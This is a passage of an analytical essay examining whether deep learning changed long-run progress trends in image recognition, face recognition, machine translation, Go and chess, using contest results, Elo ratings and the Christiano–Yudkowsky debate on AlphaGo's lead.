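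In ImageNet's own detection task, which started in 2013, the winner's average precision rose from 23 to 44, 62, 66 and 73 in successive years. More training data explains little of the first increase, since Amsterdam's 2013 system gained only 3.7 points when its developers retrained it on the 2014 data. Together, the two detection records show a slowdown, a jump and at least two more years of very fast progress. That is more than a level shift, although nobody can calculate an exact change of slope from two different tests.

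The older methods could still be improved in some areas. In segmentation, where a program labels every pixel, the best accuracy rose steadily each year. Between 2011 and 2012 it improved for every class except buses, helped by over 30 percent more data. Everingham and colleagues combined the outputs of the 2012 classification entries and beat the best single entry for each class by an average of 3.6 points.

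They also warn that contests reward small improvements to the previous year's winner, so researchers may abandon a new method before it has time to mature. Results in such a contest would tend to improve smoothly until an outside method was good enough to win immediately. Some of the abruptness of 2012 and 2013 may therefore come from how researchers competed rather than from how quickly neural networks were improving.

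### Handwritten digits and faces

Progress on MNIST, the standard test of handwritten digit recognition, nearly stopped between 2003 and 2008, when the best error rate fell only from 0.40 to 0.39 percent. Log error had fallen by 0.16–0.20 a year in the five years before this plateau, and it fell by 0.18 a year in the five years after it. Progress thus resumed at about its old rate, and the restart coincided with training on graphics processors. The MNIST record can't show the effect of switching to convolutional networks, because they already led in 1998.

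Other methods did no better during the pause. *databases for AI* lists error rates of 0.56 percent for a support vector machine in 2002 and 0.54 and 0.59 percent for two other systems in 2007 and 2008. The pattern depends on very few mistakes, though. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so the whole improvement from 2003 to 2013 was 19 fewer errors.

The US government has tested face recognition since the 1990s. The usual measure is how often a program fails to match two pictures of the same person when it is set to wrongly accept only one in 1,000 pairs of pictures of different people. Grace's chart shows this failure rate falling across government tests up to 2006, before deep learning. In NIST's results, the lowest failure rate was about 20 percent in 2002 and 1 percent in 2006, although the later test used sharper pictures. Grace also reports that the US Department of Defense's annual biometrics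 budget doubled from $377 million in 2007 to $770 million in 2011.

NIST later measured how often the best program failed to find the right person in a large database. The failure rate was 5 percent in 2010, 4 percent in 2014 and 0.2 percent in 2018, by which time developers had switched to convolutional networks. This roughly twentyfold drop in four years was about as large as the earlier one, which happened without deep learning, and it followed a period of slow progress. The tasks and pictures differ too much for a close comparison of the two rates, but progress in face recognition looks more like a return to an earlier fast pace than a lasting change to a new one.

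### Reading the end of the ImageNet series

ImageNet progress appears to slow after 2015, from an average fall in log error of 0.73 a year to 0.34. The wrong labels that Northcutt and colleagues found may account for part of this slowdown, because a program is marked wrong if none of its five guesses matches the label, even when the label itself is wrong.

If 1 percent of the pictures have labels that no sensible program would guess, subtracting one point from every winner's error rate corrects for them. The average fall is then 0.86 a year up to 2015 and 0.53 afterwards. The slowdown becomes smaller but doesn't disappear, and the contrast with the years before 2012 grows. Label errors therefore can't explain the bend and, if anything, make it look smaller.

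Comparisons with people don't give a firm lower limit for the error rate either. Russakovsky and colleagues had one person practise on 500 pictures and then label 1,500 more, at about one a minute, though telling apart similar breeds of dog or bird could take several minutes. This person's error rate was 5.1 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), five people tried the task without such training, and their median error rate was 19 percent. AlexNet did better than that in 2012, and the 2015 winner beat the trained annotator. Both human results depend on how well people know the 1,000 categories, many of which are obscure.

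Another worry is that researchers had tuned their networks to the same set of images for years. In 2019 a team at Berkeley collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as possible. Networks that had done well on the old images were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new ones, counting only their first guess. But their ranking stayed nearly the same, and the better networks lost slightly less accuracy. So ImageNet scores are too high in absolute terms, but the progress from one network to the next was real.

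By 2017 the contest barely distinguished the best teams. The top four had error rates between 2.25 and 2.96 percent, all at or below the previous year's winning rate. ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017) announced that year's contest as the last, and Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, took over the tasks.

Since then researchers have mostly reported top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first guess, on validation images with public labels. These results don't continue the official series. AI Impacts describes slower progress up to 2020, and Google systems reached 91.0 percent in 2022 and 91.1 percent in 2023. No official contest result exists for 2025 or 2026. The original test had little room left to show improvement by 2023, because only 9 percent of answers were counted as wrong and nearly 6 percent of the labels are faulty. A slightly higher score today would therefore be weak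 evidence of better image recognition.

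## Did the machine translation curve bend?

Translation contests usually set new texts every year, so winning scores depend on the difficulty of the texts as well as the quality of the programs. Speech recognition had the same problem, but in translation it is large enough to hide years of progress. BLEU isn't an error rate, so the comparison here uses BLEU points per year instead of log error.

### From phrase tables to networks

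A phrase-based system splits a sentence into short runs of words and looks up translations for each run in a table learned from translated texts. It then searches for the choice and order of phrases with the best total score. The score combines many features, including a language model's estimate of how natural the output sounds. Syntax-based systems use grammar rules as well as phrases, which helps them with larger changes of word order, such as moving a German verb from the end of a clause.

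A neural encoder-decoder uses one network for the whole translation process. The encoder turns the source sentence into numbers, and the decoder writes the translation one word at a time. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the whole source sentence and everything it has written so far. Neural translations tend to be more grammatical than phrase-based ones because phrase-based systems treat the parts of a sentence as largely independent.

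### A decline that came from the test

The 2017 survey found no clear trend in translation, partly because the best Arabic-to-English score in NIST's contests fell between 2008 and 2012. The best Chinese-to-English score also fell, from 32.0 in 2008 (NIST 2008) to 31.6 on the new texts used in 2012.

However, NIST had kept a second set of texts hidden since 2008. Teams translated it, submitted the output and deleted their copies, so they could not practise on it. NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012) gives the scores of teams that took part more than once. On the hidden Arabic texts, the American company BBN improved from 41.9 in 2008 to 43.8 in 2009 and 49.5 in 2012. The same system scored 40.9 on the new texts. Changing the texts therefore moved BBN's score by 8.6 points, more than the 7.6 points it had gained on the hidden texts since 2008.

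The best listed score on the hidden texts rose by about 1.9 points a year in Arabic and 0.8 in Chinese. These rates may be slightly too high because the list leaves out Google, which beat BBN by two points on the public Arabic test in 2008 but did not return in 2012. Still, translation was clearly improving before neural networks became dominant.

The WMT contest shows the same problem in the opposite direction. The University of Edinburgh's phrase-based English-to-German system scored 20.1 in 2014 (Koehn 2015, *Machine Translation*) and 28.4 in 2016. Almost none of that increase came from progress in the system, which improved by only 0.6 points on a fixed set of texts over those two years.

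Scores from the two contests don't belong on one graph either. NIST's 2008 contest compared each output with four human translations, and a match with any of them counted. WMT normally uses only one human translation, which lowers scores.

### How fast were the older methods improving?

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2014), in *Is Machine Translation Getting Better over Time?*, tried to correct for the changing texts. They compared the best WMT systems of 2007 and 2012, and had one newer system translate both years' texts. It scored 11.4 points lower on the 2012 texts, which suggests they were much harder. The best systems' average score had risen by only 2.1 points, but adding the 11.4 gives a gain of 13.5 points over five years, or 2.7 a year. The corrected gain was 1.5 points a year for English-to-German and 2.2 for English-to-French.

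The correction is probably too large. The 2007 texts had been public for years, so the newer system may have trained on them or on similar material. In Czech-to-English, it scored 52.3 on the 2007 texts and 25.0 on the 2012 texts, a suspiciously wide gap. Without the correction, the rates would be 0.5 points a year for English-to-German and 0.9 for English-to-French. The true rates probably lie between these and the corrected ones.

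### Two curves that crossed

The best before-and-after comparison comes from the University of Edinburgh. Sennrich (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation*, gives BLEU scores for systems from each year, all tested on the English-to-German texts from the 2013 contest. A later talk with the same title, Sennrich (2018), adds the score for 2017. All the systems are Edinburgh's except the 2015 neural system, which came from the University of Montréal.

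| Method | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 | – |
| Syntax-based | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 | – |
| Neural | – | – | 18.9 | 24.7 | 26.0 |
| Best of the three | 20.3 | 20.9 | 22.0 | 24.7 | 26.0 |

The best score rose by 0.85 points a year from 2013 to 2015 and by 2.0 a year from 2015 to 2017. Most of the later gain came in 2016, when the neural system beat the previous best by 2.7 points. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken about three years, so the system was roughly two years ahead of trend. The gain of 1.3 points in 2017 was also above the earlier rate. These numbers fit a jump followed by a somewhat steeper slope, but one year of data after the jump is too little to establish a new slope.

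Neural networks contributed even to the earlier rate of improvement. The syntax-based system of 2015 contained neural components, and Koehn reports that such components raised its score on the 2013 texts from 20.0 to 21.0 in one experiment. The phrase-based system improved by only 0.4 points a year, and at that pace it would have needed eight more years after 2016 to match the neural system.

Neural translation at first scored below the older methods. In 2015 the Montréal system was 1.9 points behind Edinburgh's phrase-based system and 3.1 points behind its syntax-based one. A year later the neural score was 5.8 points higher, though part of that gain may reflect differences between the two universities. The early neural scores set no record, so the record series doesn't show neural translation improving before it overtook the older methods. Plotting the neural scores separately would have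 given some warning of the change.

Exactly when neural systems overtook statistical ones depends on the languages and on what counts as one system. In June 2015, Koehn compared Montréal's results with those of the best statistical systems, both phrase-based and syntax-based. The neural system trailed in four of five language directions, including by 1.4 points in German-to-English and 6.1 in Finnish-to-English, and led by 0.2 in English-to-Czech. But an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, scored 24.9 in English-to-German, compared with 24.0 for the best statistical system.

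### What lifted the neural curve?

The older systems' language models could learn from target-language text that had no translation. The first neural systems learned only from sentence pairs, which are much scarcer. Edinburgh removed this disadvantage by using back-translation to make artificial pairs.

Without artificial sentence pairs, the encoder-decoder design would not have overtaken phrase-based systems in the 2016 contest. In English-to-German, a single Edinburgh network trained only on real pairs scored 26.8, below the university's phrase-based system at 28.4. Adding artificial pairs raised its score to 31.6, and an ensemble reached 33.1. In all eight directions that the team entered, Sennrich lists a lower score for the network without artificial pairs than for the best phrase-based entry.

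### Progress up to the Transformer

Researchers adopted the WMT 2014 texts as a fixed test for new neural systems. The Transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, relies on attention instead of reading a sentence one word at a time.

| System | English-to-German | English-to-French |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system, 2014 | 20.7 | 37.0 |
| Google's neural system, 2016 (single network) | 24.6 | 39.9 |
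| Google's neural system, 2016 (ensemble) | 26.3 | 41.2 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 28.4 | 41.8 |

These figures work out to 2.6 points a year in English-to-German and 1.6 in English-to-French. The first neural record in English-to-French, set in autumn 2014, was only half a point above the phrase-based one, so the curve barely shows where neural systems overtook phrase-based ones.

The English-to-German curve bent upward. Its record rose about three times as fast as Edinburgh's best score had between 2013 and 2015, and faster than even the corrected rate of 1.5 points a year for 2007 to 2012. If that corrected rate is roughly right, progress had slowed before neural networks arrived, and part of the later rise was a return to the earlier pace, as in speech recognition.

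For English-to-French, the rate of 1.6 points a year falls between the uncorrected and corrected rates for the older methods, so the record doesn't show whether progress sped up. A point may also be harder to gain at 40 than at 25, which would make progress in French look slower than it was.

The older methods soon fell far behind. *The University of Cambridge's Machine Translation Systems for WMT18* (2018) reports that its phrase-based systems were often more than 10 points below its strongest neural models, though combining the two still helped. Part of this gap may be because most researchers had stopped working on phrase-based translation by then.

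### What human judges noticed

BLEU counts runs of words that match a human translation, regardless of meaning. Sennrich's talk includes a German sentence about the US central bank, which a human translated as "A year later, Fed officials reversed those cuts." Edinburgh's neural system wrote "FedEx officials" instead, and its phrase-based system wrote that "the Fed representatives made these cuts", which is the opposite of what happened. Both translations contain a serious error, but the neural one reads perfectly. Scored on its own, the neural sentence gets about 66 and the phrase-based one about 29.

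Across whole contests, BLEU tended to understate the advantage of neural systems. In WMT's 2016 human rankings, Edinburgh's neural system won outright in four language directions, tied for first in three and tied for second in one. In Romanian-to-English, it scored 1.3 BLEU points below Edinburgh's phrase-based system, but the judges ranked it higher.

BLEU undervalued both neural systems and a rule-based program built on handwritten grammar rules and dictionaries. The rule-based program won English-to-Russian by a wide margin, although eight of its eleven rivals had higher BLEU scores. BLEU may therefore have favoured statistical systems, which assemble their output from short word sequences like those BLEU counts.

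Human ratings from 2016 show a difference in fluency that BLEU scores barely reflected. People rated translations into English separately for fluency (whether the English was good) and adequacy (whether the translation kept the meaning), each out of 100. Sennrich compares Edinburgh's neural system with an anonymous online service, which probably still used older methods. Averaged over four source languages, the two had almost the same BLEU score, 33.0 and 32.7. The neural system scored 1 point higher on adequacy but almost 9 points higher on fluency.

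Graham and colleagues had used a similar 100-point scale and found that fluency and adequacy each improved by about 2 points a year between 2007 and 2012, after correcting for harder texts. By this rough comparison, the neural system's lead equaled about four years of earlier progress in fluency but only half a year in adequacy. The size of the jump therefore depends on whether a reader cares more about smooth text or about accurate meaning, as someone checking a contract would.

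Other evidence suggests broader gains. In a 2015 contest, people corrected the output of phrase-based and neural systems, and researchers counted the changes. Sennrich reports that the corrections, excluding moved words, came to 28.3 percent of the text for a phrase-based system and 21.7 percent for a neural one, a reduction of 23 percent. The neural system also needed fewer than half as many changes of word order. Unlike BLEU, the share of text corrected is an error rate, but a single comparison can't show whether the pace of progress changed.

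Google's own evaluation in 2016 was more favourable still. People rated translations from the company's old system, its neural system and human translators. The neural system closed roughly 60 to 87 percent of the ratings gap between the old system and the humans, depending on the languages. The old system's ratings were already fairly close to the human ones, so the ratings themselves rose by a smaller percentage. The test also used simple, isolated sentences, which hides mistakes that are only visible in context, such as a pronoun that doesn't match the previous sentence.

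BLEU could also overstate progress. In English-to-German, Graham and colleagues found a corrected gain of 7.5 BLEU points between 2007 and 2012, but people rated fluency no higher and adequacy only 2.9 points higher. If BLEU overstated the progress of older methods and understated that of neural networks, the curve for English-to-German translation quality bent more sharply than the BLEU curve. This is only a reasonable guess, because the evidence for the two biases comes from different tests and language pairs.

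### Does anyone still trust BLEU?

WMT no longer uses automatic scores to decide its results. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic ranking may favour systems that generate several translations and use a scoring method to choose among them. Such a system can score higher by fitting the metric without translating any better. The organisers call human evaluation "more reliable" and use it to replace the automatic ranking.

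Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) used professional annotators for the official results in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, and in most language pairs these annotators marked the faulty passages in each translation. The paper's subtitle, "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets", points to another difficulty with long records, since texts that separated the systems of 2014 may be too easy for current ones. In *WMT26 General MT shared task*, a notice for the 2026 contest, Kocmi (2026) promises human evaluation for every system, with no preselection by automatic metrics.

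These changes make each year's ranking more reliable, but the new scores can't be used to continue the old curves. Human scores from different years depend on the texts and the judges, so to measure progress since 2017, people would have to rate old and new systems side by side on the same texts.

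## How far ahead of trend was AlphaGo?

Every game of Go has a winner, so Go avoids the scoring problem that translation has. But no single test covers the whole history of Go programs, so the record combines exhibition games, server ratings and matches between programs.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 9 dan. A handicap of about one stone evens a game between amateurs one grade apart. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. Programs earned ranks by playing people on KGS, an internet Go server, and Elo ratings by playing one another on CGOS, a server for programs. DeepMind treats one amateur grade on KGS as roughly 230 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player wins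 79 percent of games.

### Programs built on rules and patterns

Early Go programs chose moves with handwritten rules and stored patterns of stones. Chess-style search worked poorly because programmers had no good formula for scoring Go positions and Go had far more possible moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, put the number of legal moves per turn at about 250 in Go and 35 in chess.

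The best evidence from this period comes from prizes offered by the Ing Foundation in Taiwan. Each year, the winner of its computer tournament played three young players, who in later years were trainee professionals of about amateur 6 dan strength. The program earned a prize if it won two of the three games with a given handicap. According to computer-go.info, a website that lists public games between people and programs, Goliath won the 17-stone prize in 1991. HandTalk won the prizes for 15 and 13 stones in 1995 and for 11 stones in 1997, so the winning handicap fell by six stones in six years. Progress then stalled, and the programs that tried for the nine-stone prize in 1998, 1999 and 2000 lost all nine games.

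These results probably overstate the programs' strength, because people who knew a program's weaknesses could do far better against it. In 1998 the 5 dan player Martin Müller gave The Many Faces of Go, which competed for the Ing prize that year, a 29-stone handicap and still won. Judging by HandTalk's results, about ten stones should have made the game even. The British Go Association's *Computer / Human Go Challenge* suggests 8 kyu as a reasonable rating for Go4++, the 1999 tournament winner, but warns that such ratings are difficult to assign because results depend on how well the opponent knows the program's weaknesses.

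### Did tree search bend the curve?

Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs adopted in 2006, evaluates positions by simulating games, so it doesn't need a scoring formula. The program plays from the current position to the end of the game, using quick and partly random moves, and records who won. It repeats this thousands of times and stores the first moves of each simulated game in a tree, along with how often each move led to a win. In later simulations, the program mostly follows moves that have done well but sometimes tries neglected ones, so the tree grows deepest along the most promising lines of play.

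Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, write that Monte-Carlo tree search "revolutionised" the performance of Go programs. They worked on MoGo, the first program to reach dan level on a small 9 by 9 board. To see whether the method also changed the long-run rate of progress on the full board, we need to put results against different opponents on one scale.

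computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* does this by assuming that one amateur grade is worth one stone and one professional grade a third of a stone. It treats a 9 dan professional as equal to a 9 dan amateur, and a handicap of n stones as worth n minus a half. The table applies these rules to some of the best results.

| Date | Program and result | Implied strength | Stones gained per year since previous row |
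|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1991 | Goliath wins with 17 stones against 5 dan amateurs | 12–13 kyu | – |
| Nov 1997 | HandTalk wins with 11 stones against players of about 6 dan | 5–6 kyu | 1.2 |
| Aug 2008 | MoGo wins with 9 stones against an 8 dan professional | 1 kyu | 0.4 |
| Mar 2012 | Zen wins with 4 stones against a 9 dan professional | 5–6 dan | 1.5 |
| Mar 2015 | DolBaram wins with 4 stones against a 9 dan professional | 5–6 dan | 0 |
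| Mar 2016 | AlphaGo wins without a handicap against a 9 dan professional | 9 dan or above | At least 3.5 |

Several rows each depend on a single game, so the rates are rough. For example, a month later MoGo's opponent beat it twice when it had only seven handicap stones.

Tree search bent the curve upward. Progress from 2008 to 2012 was more than three times as fast as in the previous decade, but only slightly faster than in the early 1990s, so tree search seems to have restored roughly the earlier pace. From 1991 to 2012, programs gained about 0.8 stones a year, close to the one stone a year that Grace found over three decades.

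Tree search also let Go programs benefit from faster computers again. According to computer-go.info, extra processing power hardly helped them between about 2000 and 2006, whereas a tree search can split its simulations among many processors. Tests that Grace cites suggest doubling computing power added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. MoGo used 3,200 processor cores for its win in 2008, but Zen used only 22 for its win in 2012, so better software must account for much of the later progress.

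The server ratings show the same rise. According to the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), Zen was the first program to hold 3 dan consistently, in August 2010, and it reached 5 dan within a year. *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012) reports that by March 2012 Zen had won 62 percent of 58 rated games at 6 dan. One commenter there wrote that taking even two years to reach the next grade would be a major slowdown. In DeepMind's 2015 tests, Zen and Crazy Stone, another leading program, still had a top rank of 6 dan.

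CGOS gives a different impression. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) describes slow progress from 2006 to 2012 and a big jump on the full board in 2016, when programs with deep learning arrived. The server fixes the old program GNU Go at 1,800 points, so ratings should be comparable over time. But the server was offline from 2012 to 2015, so the jump would include any progress made in those years.

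### Neural networks before AlphaGo

In 2014, two groups built deep networks that played Go without any search, and both trained them to predict the moves of strong human players. Clark and Storkey's network, described in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014), predicted up to 44.4 percent of moves correctly and consistently beat GNU Go.

*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described a 12-layer network that predicted expert moves with 55 percent accuracy, compared with 35 to 39 percent for some of the strongest earlier programs. The network beat GNU Go in 97 percent of games, while a small three-layer network won only 3 percent. Against Pachi, a tree search program, the large network won 47 percent of games when Pachi simulated 10,000 games per move, but only 11 percent when it simulated 100,000. With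 tree search added, the network beat the version without it in 87 percent of games. All four researchers later worked on AlphaGo, which continued this line of work.

Other teams were also combining neural networks with search by the time DeepMind announced AlphaGo in January 2016. Brundage's essay *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) describes two such programs. One or two researchers at Facebook had built Darkforest, which rose two or three ranks in a few months to a solid 5 dan on the Go server KGS. Zen19X, an experimental version of the Go program Zen, briefly reached the 7 dan range that January, reportedly because of neural networks.

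Zen19X was thus about one grade stronger than the version of Zen that DeepMind had tested, which cuts AlphaGo's lead over its rivals by roughly 230 Elo points. This smaller lead doesn't mean deep learning had a smaller effect, because Zen19X used it too. These programs make AlphaGo look less exceptional, but they also show that the older trend was already breaking elsewhere.

### How AlphaGo combined networks and search

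AlphaGo used two kinds of deep network to guide a tree search. One of them, the policy network, suggests moves. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from human games on KGS, and it predicted 57 percent of the human players' moves correctly. DeepMind then trained a stronger copy by having it play earlier versions of itself. Using no search, this copy won 85 percent of its games against Pachi.

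The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When the researchers trained it on whole human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to evaluate positions. They therefore generated new games with the stronger policy network and used only one position from each, again about 30 million in total.

During a game, AlphaGo first explores moves to which its policy network assigns a high probability, then relies increasingly on how well each move has scored in the search. It scores each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game. It then plays the move that the search has visited most often.

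Silver and colleagues removed these components one at a time and rated the resulting versions on the same machine.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Both networks and simulated games | 2,890 |
| Policy network and simulated games | 2,416 |
| Both networks, no simulated games | 2,177 |
| Value network and simulated games | 2,077 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1,517 |
| Simulated games only, without networks | 1,457 |

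Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 and Zen 1,888. Without its networks, AlphaGo would have been far weaker than either, so DeepMind's advantage didn't come from a better conventional search. The networks added more than 1,400 points, although they also used the machine's graphics processors.

The full version of AlphaGo, running on one machine, won 494 of its 495 games against other programs. A larger version running on many machines played Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015. It won all five formal games and three of five informal games, which allowed less time per move.

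### Brundage's case for a smaller surprise

Brundage argues that much of this lead came from hardware, a large team and a large dataset. The hardware argument relies on DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on computers of different sizes.

| CPUs | Graphics processors | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only about 250 points, or roughly one grade, above Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 CPUs and no graphics processors. Brundage suggests that the latest version of Zen19X might have been just as strong as this version of AlphaGo. The version that beat Fan Hui used 176 graphics processors.

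However, the result with one graphics processor is unusual. A second one added 557 points, while the next six together added only 152. A single processor was probably too slow to run both networks, so this version is a poor measure of how good the method was. AlphaGo also had only two seconds per move in these tests, compared with five for Crazy Stone and Zen in theirs. With two graphics processors, which would fit in a desktop computer, AlphaGo was about 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone. The version that played Fan Hui used 25 times as many CPUs and 88 times as many graphics processors, and was about 400 points stronger. By this comparison, the extra hardware accounts for around a third of AlphaGo's lead.

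Team size is harder to adjust for. Brundage counts 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, whereas Grace found that individuals, pairs or university groups had written most Go programs. A large team of specialists might have beaten the trend even with older methods. But small teams also improved quickly once they could copy DeepMind's approach. *Zen19K 8d* (2016) reports that Zen reached 8 dan on KGS in August 2016, after its developers added a value network. That was two grades above its rank in DeepMind's tests, and it came after more than three years without a new grade. Zen was running on a server with four graphics processors.

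The argument about data has weakened since. Brundage wrote that nobody could know how much AlphaGo depended on human games until DeepMind trained a version without them. DeepMind did so in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which was stronger than every earlier version. It learned from 29 million games against itself, using a great deal of computing during training in place of human data.

Brundage concludes that AlphaGo may have been "a few years ahead of schedule" on reported performance, but that it isn't obvious whether it was ahead at all after adjusting for hardware, data and effort. The first conclusion fits the ratings well, but the second relies too heavily on the version of AlphaGo that ran on one graphics processor.

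### Sixteen years of progress in five

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to AlphaGo in a 2021 online discussion about how abruptly AI might advance. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who generally expects gradual progress, thought it more informative to measure the lead after the new method had matured. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Before deep learning, Go programs improved by about 200 Elo points a year.
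2. The best DeepMind program was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012.
3. At the old rate, a gain of 3,200 points would have taken 16 years.
4. It took about five years, which leaves a lead of 11 years.
5. More powerful hardware during play explains at least two of those years.
6. Ratings based on games between related programs exaggerate differences at the top, so the lead is more like seven to nine years.

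Christiano then added a final best guess of "probably 10 years ahead" without a new calculation. This is only one year less than the lead before any deductions, so it is hard to reconcile with the steps above.

Christiano calls the program AlphaZero, but the figures are for AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives ratings for four versions of AlphaGo, so we can repeat the calculation for each. The table uses Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929 as the level for March 2012, because the best programs had the same KGS rank then as in 2015. This is approximate, since programs can improve within a rank. The last column uses the faster pace of 2008 to 2012, which was 1.5 stones, or about 345 points, a year.

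| Version | Date | Elo | Years ahead at 200 points a year | Years ahead at 345 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Oct 2015 | 3,144 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Mar 2016 | 3,739 | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| AlphaGo Master | Jan 2017 | 4,858 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Oct 2017 | 5,185 | 10.7 | 3.8 |

AlphaGo was only modestly ahead of the long-run trend when it beat Fan Hui. Most of its eventual lead came over the next two years, when its rating rose by about 1,000 points a year, five times Christiano's figure for the prior rate. Go therefore had an initial jump followed by a period of much faster progress.

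The estimate of AlphaGo's lead depends more on which earlier rate of progress is used as the trend than on any of Christiano's deductions. If the 2008 to 2012 pace could have continued, AlphaGo Fan was exactly on trend and AlphaGo Zero was about four years ahead. If the plateau from 2012 to 2015 was the real trend, the older methods might never have reached AlphaGo's level. The long-run average is the most defensible choice because it includes both fast and slow periods.

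The deduction for self-play should also be larger. A program that learns from games against related programs can become especially good at beating them. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their rating calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high". But AlphaGo Zero gained 3,256 points over Crazy Stone, and the 1,446 of those above AlphaGo Lee's rating depend on games between DeepMind's own programs. If half of those 1,446 points are an artefact, AlphaGo Zero's lead over the trend falls from 10.7 years to about seven.

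AlphaGo Master's games against people offer a rough check on its rating. It beat top professionals online 60 times in a row. A player rated about 770 Elo points above their opponents has an even chance of doing that. Brundage puts Lee Sedol at around 3,500, so if Master's opponents were about as strong, a rating near 4,300 would be enough to explain the result. That would put Master about seven years ahead of trend instead of ten. Since it never lost, it could have been stronger.

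Also subtracting two years for hardware would leave AlphaGo Zero about five years ahead of trend. A range of five to ten years therefore seems reasonable for late 2017, and Christiano's final guess is at the upper end of that range.

### Yudkowsky's decade and the trouble with stones

When DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that AlphaGo had broken the trend in computer Go by at least a decade, and he attributed this observation to DeepMind. In the AlphaGo paper, however, DeepMind wrote that people had believed such a win to be "at least a decade away", which describes expectations rather than the trend. Rémi Coulom, who created the Go program Crazy Stone, had made a forecast like that, but an extrapolation that Hiroshi Yamashita published in 2011 was off by only about a year.

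The ratings don't support the claim that the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was a decade ahead of trend. Even if we compare it with the best programs of 2015 instead of those of 2012, its lead of about 1,200 points equals only six years of progress at the old pace. Yudkowsky's figure is much closer to Christiano's later estimate for AlphaGo Zero.

By 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more about what AlphaGo's lead over the trend meant than about its size. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo as evidence that new algorithms can produce sudden gains in ability. Christiano replied that large gains were possible in Go because so few people had tried to build better programs. On this view, a field that already attracts heavy investment should advance more smoothly.

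They also argued about units. Christiano first estimated the lead in stones, at five or six years. Yudkowsky objected that someone could search for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable in hindsight, and asked what the history of chess would look like in pawn handicaps. Christiano answered that "stone" here just meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph of earlier progress dated from before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted this. But when Christiano redid the calculation in Elo, his estimate rose to about ten years.

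The objection does apply to real handicaps. Under computer-go.info's rules, programs gained at least 3.5 stones between Zen's win with four handicap stones in 2012 and AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in 2016. If they gained only that minimum, AlphaGo was half a year behind a trend of one stone a year, whereas the same version was five years ahead of the trend in Elo.

DeepMind's handicap games help explain the difference. The researchers gave three rival programs four stones, which under their rules counted as three free moves. Each free move was worth about 150 Elo points to Pachi, 175 to Zen and 200 to Crazy Stone, the strongest of the three. Three programs are a small sample, but the pattern suggests a stone reflects a larger skill gap between strong players than between weak ones. If so, counting stones understates progress at the top, and Elo is the better scale for judging AlphaGo.

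Games in which programs received a handicap also couldn't show how far AlphaGo surpassed human play. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play, which they reached in 2017. After that, no person was strong enough to measure them in an even game, so only games between programs or games with a handicap in the human's favour could show further progress.

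## Where did long-run trends stay the same?

Progress in speech, images, translation and Go sped up. Other fields seem to have kept to their earlier trends, though for different reasons. Chess programs adopted neural networks and kept improving at about the same rate. In other fields, older methods stayed ahead for years, or neural networks looked better only because researchers compared them with badly tuned alternatives. Some conclusions that a trend hadn't changed were also premature.

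### Chess before neural networks

The longest chess record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, whose members played programs against each other and published ratings from 1984 to 2023. The top rating rose from 1,631 at the end of 1984 to 2,935 at the end of 2007. That is 57 Elo points a year, close to the 50 a year Grace estimated over four decades.

The largest jump in the record came in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 took the lead without a neural network. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* puts Rybka four years ahead of trend. Without the 120 points that the average program gained when the association switched to faster computers, it would have been about two years ahead.

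No chess program beat Rybka's 2008 rating until 2013, and by 2012 the top rating, which had been ahead of the trend, was back on the line drawn through the 1984 and 2007 ratings. Extending that line to 2019 gives a rating of 3,615. The actual top rating that year was 3,529, about a year and a half behind the line.

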